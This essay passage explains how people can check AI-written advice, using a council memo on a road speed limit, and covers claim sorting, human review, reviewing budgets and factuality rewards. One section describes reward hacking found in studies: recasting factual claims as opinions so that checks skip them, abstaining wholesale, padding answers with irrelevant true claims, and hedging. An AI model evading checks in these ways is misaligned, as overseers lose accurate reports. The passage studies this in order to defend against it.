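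4. Pass every finding on to the parts that depend on it.
5. Report the results for each kind separately, and list what nobody checked.

The fourth step is easy to leave out, because each check can run without it. For the council's memo, it changes the result.

### The memo from start to finish

Splitting the memo produces 14 parts: seven checkable facts, three forecasts and four value judgments. Suppose the checks return these (invented) findings.

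| Sentence | Check | Finding | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 212 injury collisions in 2025 | Police records | Confirmed | The memo gives no earlier figure, so the total shows no trend |
| 2. Speeds fell by 3 mph | Speed survey | Confirmed | Nobody measured speeds on nearby streets |
| 3. The trial caused the fall | Comparison with similar streets | The trial explains about a third of the fall | The rest of the difference could be chance or an unusually bad year before the trial |
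| 4. Below 180 in 2027 if extended | Past records and a contradiction check | The model says 80%, but only 30% of past periods saw such a fall, and it gave "below 200" just 70% | Nobody will know until early 2028, or ever if the council votes no |
| 5. The delay is a minor cost | Journey times, then argument review | One minute per trip is right, but the memo omits bus passengers | Reviewers disagree about how to weigh delay against injuries |
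| 6. The trial was a success | Search for a target, then argument review | The council set no target, and the claim relies on sentence 3 | What the council would count as success |
| 7. The council should extend the limit | Legal check, forecast checks and argument review | The council has the power, but the case is weaker than the memo suggests | Nobody compared other uses of the money, and the council must decide whether it accepts the value premise |

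The finding on sentence 3 comes from comparing the trial streets with similar streets that kept the old limit. Injury collisions fell by 30 per cent on the trial streets, from 50 to 35, and by 20 per cent on the other streets. Without the trial, the trial streets would probably have had about 40 collisions, so the trial accounts for about five of the 15-collision drop.

The model had estimated that an extension would prevent 12 injury collisions a year, assuming that the trial caused the whole fall in collisions. If the true effect is a third as large, an extension would prevent about four. The delay for each collision prevented then rises from 7,600 hours to about 23,000, and a reviewer who accepted the first figure might well reject the second. If the fact-check and the argument review ran at the same time, that reviewer would be using the wrong figure.

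The report should give counts for the facts, a probability and a baseline for each forecast, and a list of faults and disagreements for the judgments, rather than a single combined score, which would mean very little. Two of the three stated claims about the past passed (0.67), the model gave its forecast a probability of 0.80, and the memo earned 0.53 on the invented rubric for its reasoning, so the average is 0.67. If the model raised its forecast to 0.95 without any new evidence, the average would rise to 0.72.

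It should open with what nobody has checked, including whether another measure would prevent more injuries for the same money.

### One check or several

The sorter can't always classify a claim. "The trial has made the town centre calmer" could be a factual claim about traffic or a value judgment about what the place is like. Sending it to only one check takes little work and gives a single clear result, but if the label is wrong, the claim may not get the check it needs.

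A second check is worth running when p × v is greater than c, where p is the chance that the claim is of the kind the second check tests, v is the average loss the check prevents on claims of that kind, and c is what the check costs. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a "judgment" is really a factual claim, and a fact-check prevents £40 of loss on average on factual claims, the expected benefit is £8, so a £3 check is worth running. When both checks run, the pipeline should report both findings, because choosing the more favourable one would reward ambiguous wording.

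### When a person must decide

Human review doesn't improve every check. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared people with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with its majority verdict. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent for a majority vote of online raters.

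But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Letting people decide just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. Accuracy reached 91.3 per cent when the raters could also see the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict or reasoning. Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence relied on the AI too much.

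Jain and colleagues picked the 0.62 cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain from routing would probably be smaller on new ones. The benefit of seeing the evidence also disappeared as raters gained practice.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, instead used an AI judge's confidence to save money. A cheap judge called JEV compared pairs of answers and sent a pair to GPT-6 Astra whenever JEV's confidence was below 0.9, which happened for 31.5 per cent of 1,610 pairs. The combination was right 93.4 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41 per cent as much.

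The method needs to be tested where it will be used. With a different backup model, the cut-off selected by the researchers' rule lost 4.8 percentage points on a set of harder questions. They recommend setting the cut-off with about 100 labelled examples of the text that the judge will see.

The judges' confidence was useless for spotting errors in general chatbot answers that had no reference text. JEV and two GPT models agreed with human labels on only 53.5 to 56 per cent of these answers, where guessing would score 50, yet their average confidence was above 0.9. Some of the labels may be wrong, since many disputed labels in another part of the same dataset were. Still, a council memo rarely has a reference text, so an overseer shouldn't let a judge's confidence alone decide which recommendations a person sees.

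People should make some decisions no matter how accurate the software is. The council must decide whether to accept a value premise that careful reviewers still disagree about, and how strong the evidence must be before it spends money. A person should also approve any premise that the sorter added to the memo if the recommendation depends on it.

### Dividing a reviewing budget

GPT-6 cost about $12 per 1,000 judgments in tests by Li, Miao and colleagues, so reviewers' time is usually the scarcer resource. An overseer can rank claims by the loss that a minute of review is expected to prevent:

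Loss prevented per minute = (e × d × L) / m

Let e be the share of claims with a fault, d the share of faults that a reviewer catches, L the average loss from an uncaught fault, and m the minutes per review. In a recommendation, a fault is something like a false premise or a serious omission, not a conclusion the reviewer dislikes. All the figures below are invented and cover one month.

| Claims | Number | e | d | L | m | Loss prevented per minute |
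|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 20 | 30% | 50% | £4,000 | 45 | £13.33 |
| Facts the checker is unsure about | 60 | 30% | 70% | £500 | 10 | £10.50 |
| Forecasts behind a recommendation | 40 | 25% | 40% | £2,000 | 20 | £10.00 |
| Facts the checker is sure about | 400 | 2% | 90% | £500 | 5 | £1.80 |
| Background claims | 500 | 10% | 80% | £10 | 5 | £0.16 |

Suppose the council can pay for 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of review. Reviewing everything in the top three rows takes 2,300 minutes and prevents an expected £26,300 of loss. Spending the same 40 hours on claims chosen at random would prevent about £10,700.

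The remaining 100 minutes are enough to check 20 claims, which the overseer should pick at random from the bottom two rows, even though this looks wasteful by the formula. The fault rates in the table are estimates, and without a random sample nobody would find out if the checker's confident verdicts were wrong 10 per cent of the time instead of 2.

The losses are even harder to estimate, so their effect on the plan is worth testing. In this example, the loss from a faulty recommendation would have to fall from £4,000 to below £540 before checking the confident facts became a better use of the time. The plan is therefore still sensible even if the council has badly overestimated that loss.

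### How a model can gain by avoiding checks

A model evades a check when its output scores better because a flawed claim no longer reaches the check that would have caught the flaw. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward.

Under VeriScore, the council's memo had three verifiable claims, two of them supported, and a combined score of 0.57. If the model replaced "The trial caused the fall in collisions" with "The trial was a turning point for road safety", the claim extractor would probably discard the new sentence as an opinion. Precision would then rise from 67 to 100 per cent and the combined score to 0.67, although the memo would be no more accurate and the causal claim would be harder to challenge.

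Nobody seems to have shown that training produces this particular swap, but studies have found other ways in which models gain from factuality rewards.

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, rewarded two small models only when an answer contained no unsupported sentence. The share of answers meeting this standard rose from 21 to 41 per cent for a Qwen model and from 21 to 51 per cent for a DeepSeek model. But the number of factual claims per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for the Qwen model and from 19.4 to 8.6 for the DeepSeek model, and both covered less of what the questions asked for.

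An answer can become shorter without becoming evasive. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) also used an all-or-nothing reward, which a model lost if its answer contradicted documents found by a search. The number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so it had mostly dropped mistakes. However, when the researchers let training move the model further from its original behaviour, it started to earn the reward with short, uninformative answers.

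A model can learn to make fewer unsupported claims while making almost as many claims overall. In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), a model was rewarded for correcting or retracting doubtful claims, which gave it no direct reason to make fewer claims. After training, it made 10 per cent fewer unsupported claims, while its average number of claims per answer went from 63.6 to 63.4.

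**Declining to answer.** Some training methods give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right 40 per cent of the time averages −0.2 points per answer, so it scores higher by never answering. *KARL* (2026) reports that models trained this way often abstain on every question. According to *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), other researchers found that this kind of collapse also stopped models from answering questions they could still solve.

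*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that the share of a legal model's responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent after training. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had learned to avoid committing to an answer or was running out of space before it reached one.

Declining to answer can also improve a model's score without improving the model. Amatya and colleagues found that one training method raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1 to 21.5 per cent, but the model attempted fewer questions, and its accuracy over all questions stayed at about 3 per cent. Another method produced biographies with the highest precision in the comparison, but they averaged only 0.6 claims each.

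**Adding true but irrelevant claims.** Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a Llama model with rewards based on VeriScore. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Their later comparison shows the effect more systematically. Rewarding precision alone raised it from 45.0 to 69.7 per cent and increased the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5 per cent of the time. Adding a small reward for detail raised both measures further, but the judge's preference fell to 36.9 per cent. The researchers found that the model was adding general statements less relevant to the question.

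Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with a version of this reward and found supported but irrelevant claims in 36 per cent of its biographies. Every method that produced long answers had a rate between 36 and 46 per cent, so this isn't good evidence that the reward caused them. But answers with more of these claims earned higher rewards, so longer training might have made them more common.

**Hedging.** *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, describes hedging as a common way to exploit a reward. The caption "a red or orange awning" is less likely to be wrong than "a red awning". The method penalises such phrases, but the paper's main results don't show how much hedging increased without the penalty.

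Models might also evade checks by turning facts into opinions or by making forecasts too vague to resolve. These are still only predictions, since none of these studies counted either one. Chen, Asai and colleagues came closest when they found that a model trained on VeriScore tended to write superficial text and statements too general to be wrong.

There is some reason to expect both, because a claim extractor would probably discard the new wording. But most of the training questions were factual, so the models had few chances to forecast or give advice. Amatya and colleagues also found that the factuality step in several methods barely changed the model, and such weak training is unlikely to teach much evasion.

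### Making evasion harder

An overseer should give each new version of a model the same set of requests and track how many claims it makes, how often it declines to answer, and what share of its claims is of each kind. If checkable facts fall from 60 to 45 per cent of the claims while value judgments rise from 25 to 40 per cent, the cause may be the sorter, so people should label a sample of claims from both versions before concluding that the model's behaviour has changed.

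To check an individual judgment, the overseer can ask a second model for the most definite factual claim that the judgment implies, then sort and check that claim. "The trial was a turning point for road safety" might become "the trial caused collisions to fall", which a fact-checker can test. The second model may infer more than the original model meant, so the pipeline should mark the new claim as implied and, if possible, ask the original model whether it accepts the claim.

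A reviewer should also read a random sample of the text that the pipeline discards. If none of 60 sampled sentences contains a claim that deserved a check, the share of discarded sentences that do is probably below 5 per cent. The sample should come from recent output, because a model may learn during further training to put claims in text that the pipeline discards.

Penalising vagueness is riskier, because honest uncertainty can also sound vague. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts the vague phrases in a caption, allows a few without penalty, and multiplies the reward by exp(−c × the number of phrases over that limit). If c were 0.1, five phrases over the limit would cut the reward by 39 per cent. A separate check treats a hedge as an error only if the image supports a definite claim.

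A model making a forecast has no image to consult, so penalising "probably" could teach it to sound certain. Penalising a missing probability is safer than penalising a low one. A model that says "collisions could fall substantially" would lose points until it gave an event, a date and a probability. A proper scoring rule would then give it no reason to exaggerate the probability.

Rewards also need to cover what an answer should contain. Wang and colleagues wrote a checklist of required and optional points for each question, then based half the reward on having no unsupported sentences, 40 per cent on covering the checklist and 10 per cent on relevance. The Qwen model then made 24.9 claims per answer instead of 11.7, and 27 per cent of its answers had no unsupported sentences, compared with 21 per cent for the original model and 41 per cent when only support was rewarded. Rewarding only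 the checklist lowered the share to 10 per cent.

The overseer should keep at least one check out of training. A model can learn to satisfy any check it trains against, and a separate check gives the overseer a chance to notice when this happens.

### Judging the whole answer instead

Sorting the claims may be unnecessary. A strong model could judge the entire memo against a good rubric and give one verdict. This would use fewer resources and avoid sorting errors, and the model being overseen would gain nothing by changing a claim's label. The judge could also notice problems that span several sentences, such as the missing baseline.

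The results from Chen, Asai and colleagues are good evidence for this approach. They computed the reward by comparing the whole answer with retrieved documents in one step. This method processed two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time. Training with it reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers from 61.9 to 37.5 per cent, while training with VeriScore reduced it to 40.6 per cent. Scores on a test of general helpfulness stayed almost the same with their method but fell from 54.7 to 42.2 with VeriScore.

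Whole-answer judges can also be better at noticing omissions. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) gave AI judges a reference answer and a version with about half the content missing. On one set of questions, GPT-4.1 recognised 16 per cent of the incomplete answers when it split them into claims, and 46.5 per cent when it used a rubric for the whole answer. The rubric mentioned completeness and the main claim-splitting prompt did not, but the whole-answer method still ranked higher in a smaller test with other wordings.

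GPT-4.1 did best, at 87 per cent, when it split the reference into claims and looked for each one in the answer. Splitting can therefore help a judge find omissions if the judge starts from what the answer should contain. For common misconceptions, splitting the answer itself worked as well as the rubric or slightly better. It also did slightly better than the rubric on 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand with a looser standard of completeness.

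A judge that scores a whole answer without evidence is much less reliable. When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded a model based on an AI judge's general quality score, the share of incorrect claims rose from 61.9 to 65.4 per cent. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. Writing style can also affect a judge's accuracy. Li, Miao and colleagues found that JEV's accuracy fell from 85.4 to 76.6 per cent when the worse answer was written more elaborately, although GPT-6's fell by only 1.7 points.

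Whole-answer scores can also encourage omissions. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, models trained on a single score for each caption wrote shorter captions with fewer mistakes but more missing details. Their average on a separate test of caption detail fell from 69.5 to 67.9, or to 65.8 when the judge had no reference caption. A reward based on comparing individual claims raised it to 71.5.

These studies tested factual answers, captions and general preferences, so they can't show which approach is better for advice that mixes facts, forecasts and values. If the memo received only a single verdict, nobody could score its forecast in 2028 unless someone had recorded it separately. For now, it makes sense to have a judge read the whole answer for omissions and weak links between claims, and to split and sort the claims that the recommendation depends on.

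The council could test whether it needs both the sorted checks and the single judge. It could take 40 sound memos and plant one fault in a copy of each: ten false figures, ten contradictory forecasts, ten missing considerations and ten recommendations that don't follow from the reasons. Then it could run both methods on all 80 memos and compare the faults caught, false alarms and cost. If the single judge caught as many faults of every type without raising more false alarms, the council could stop sorting, though it would still need to record the forecasts.
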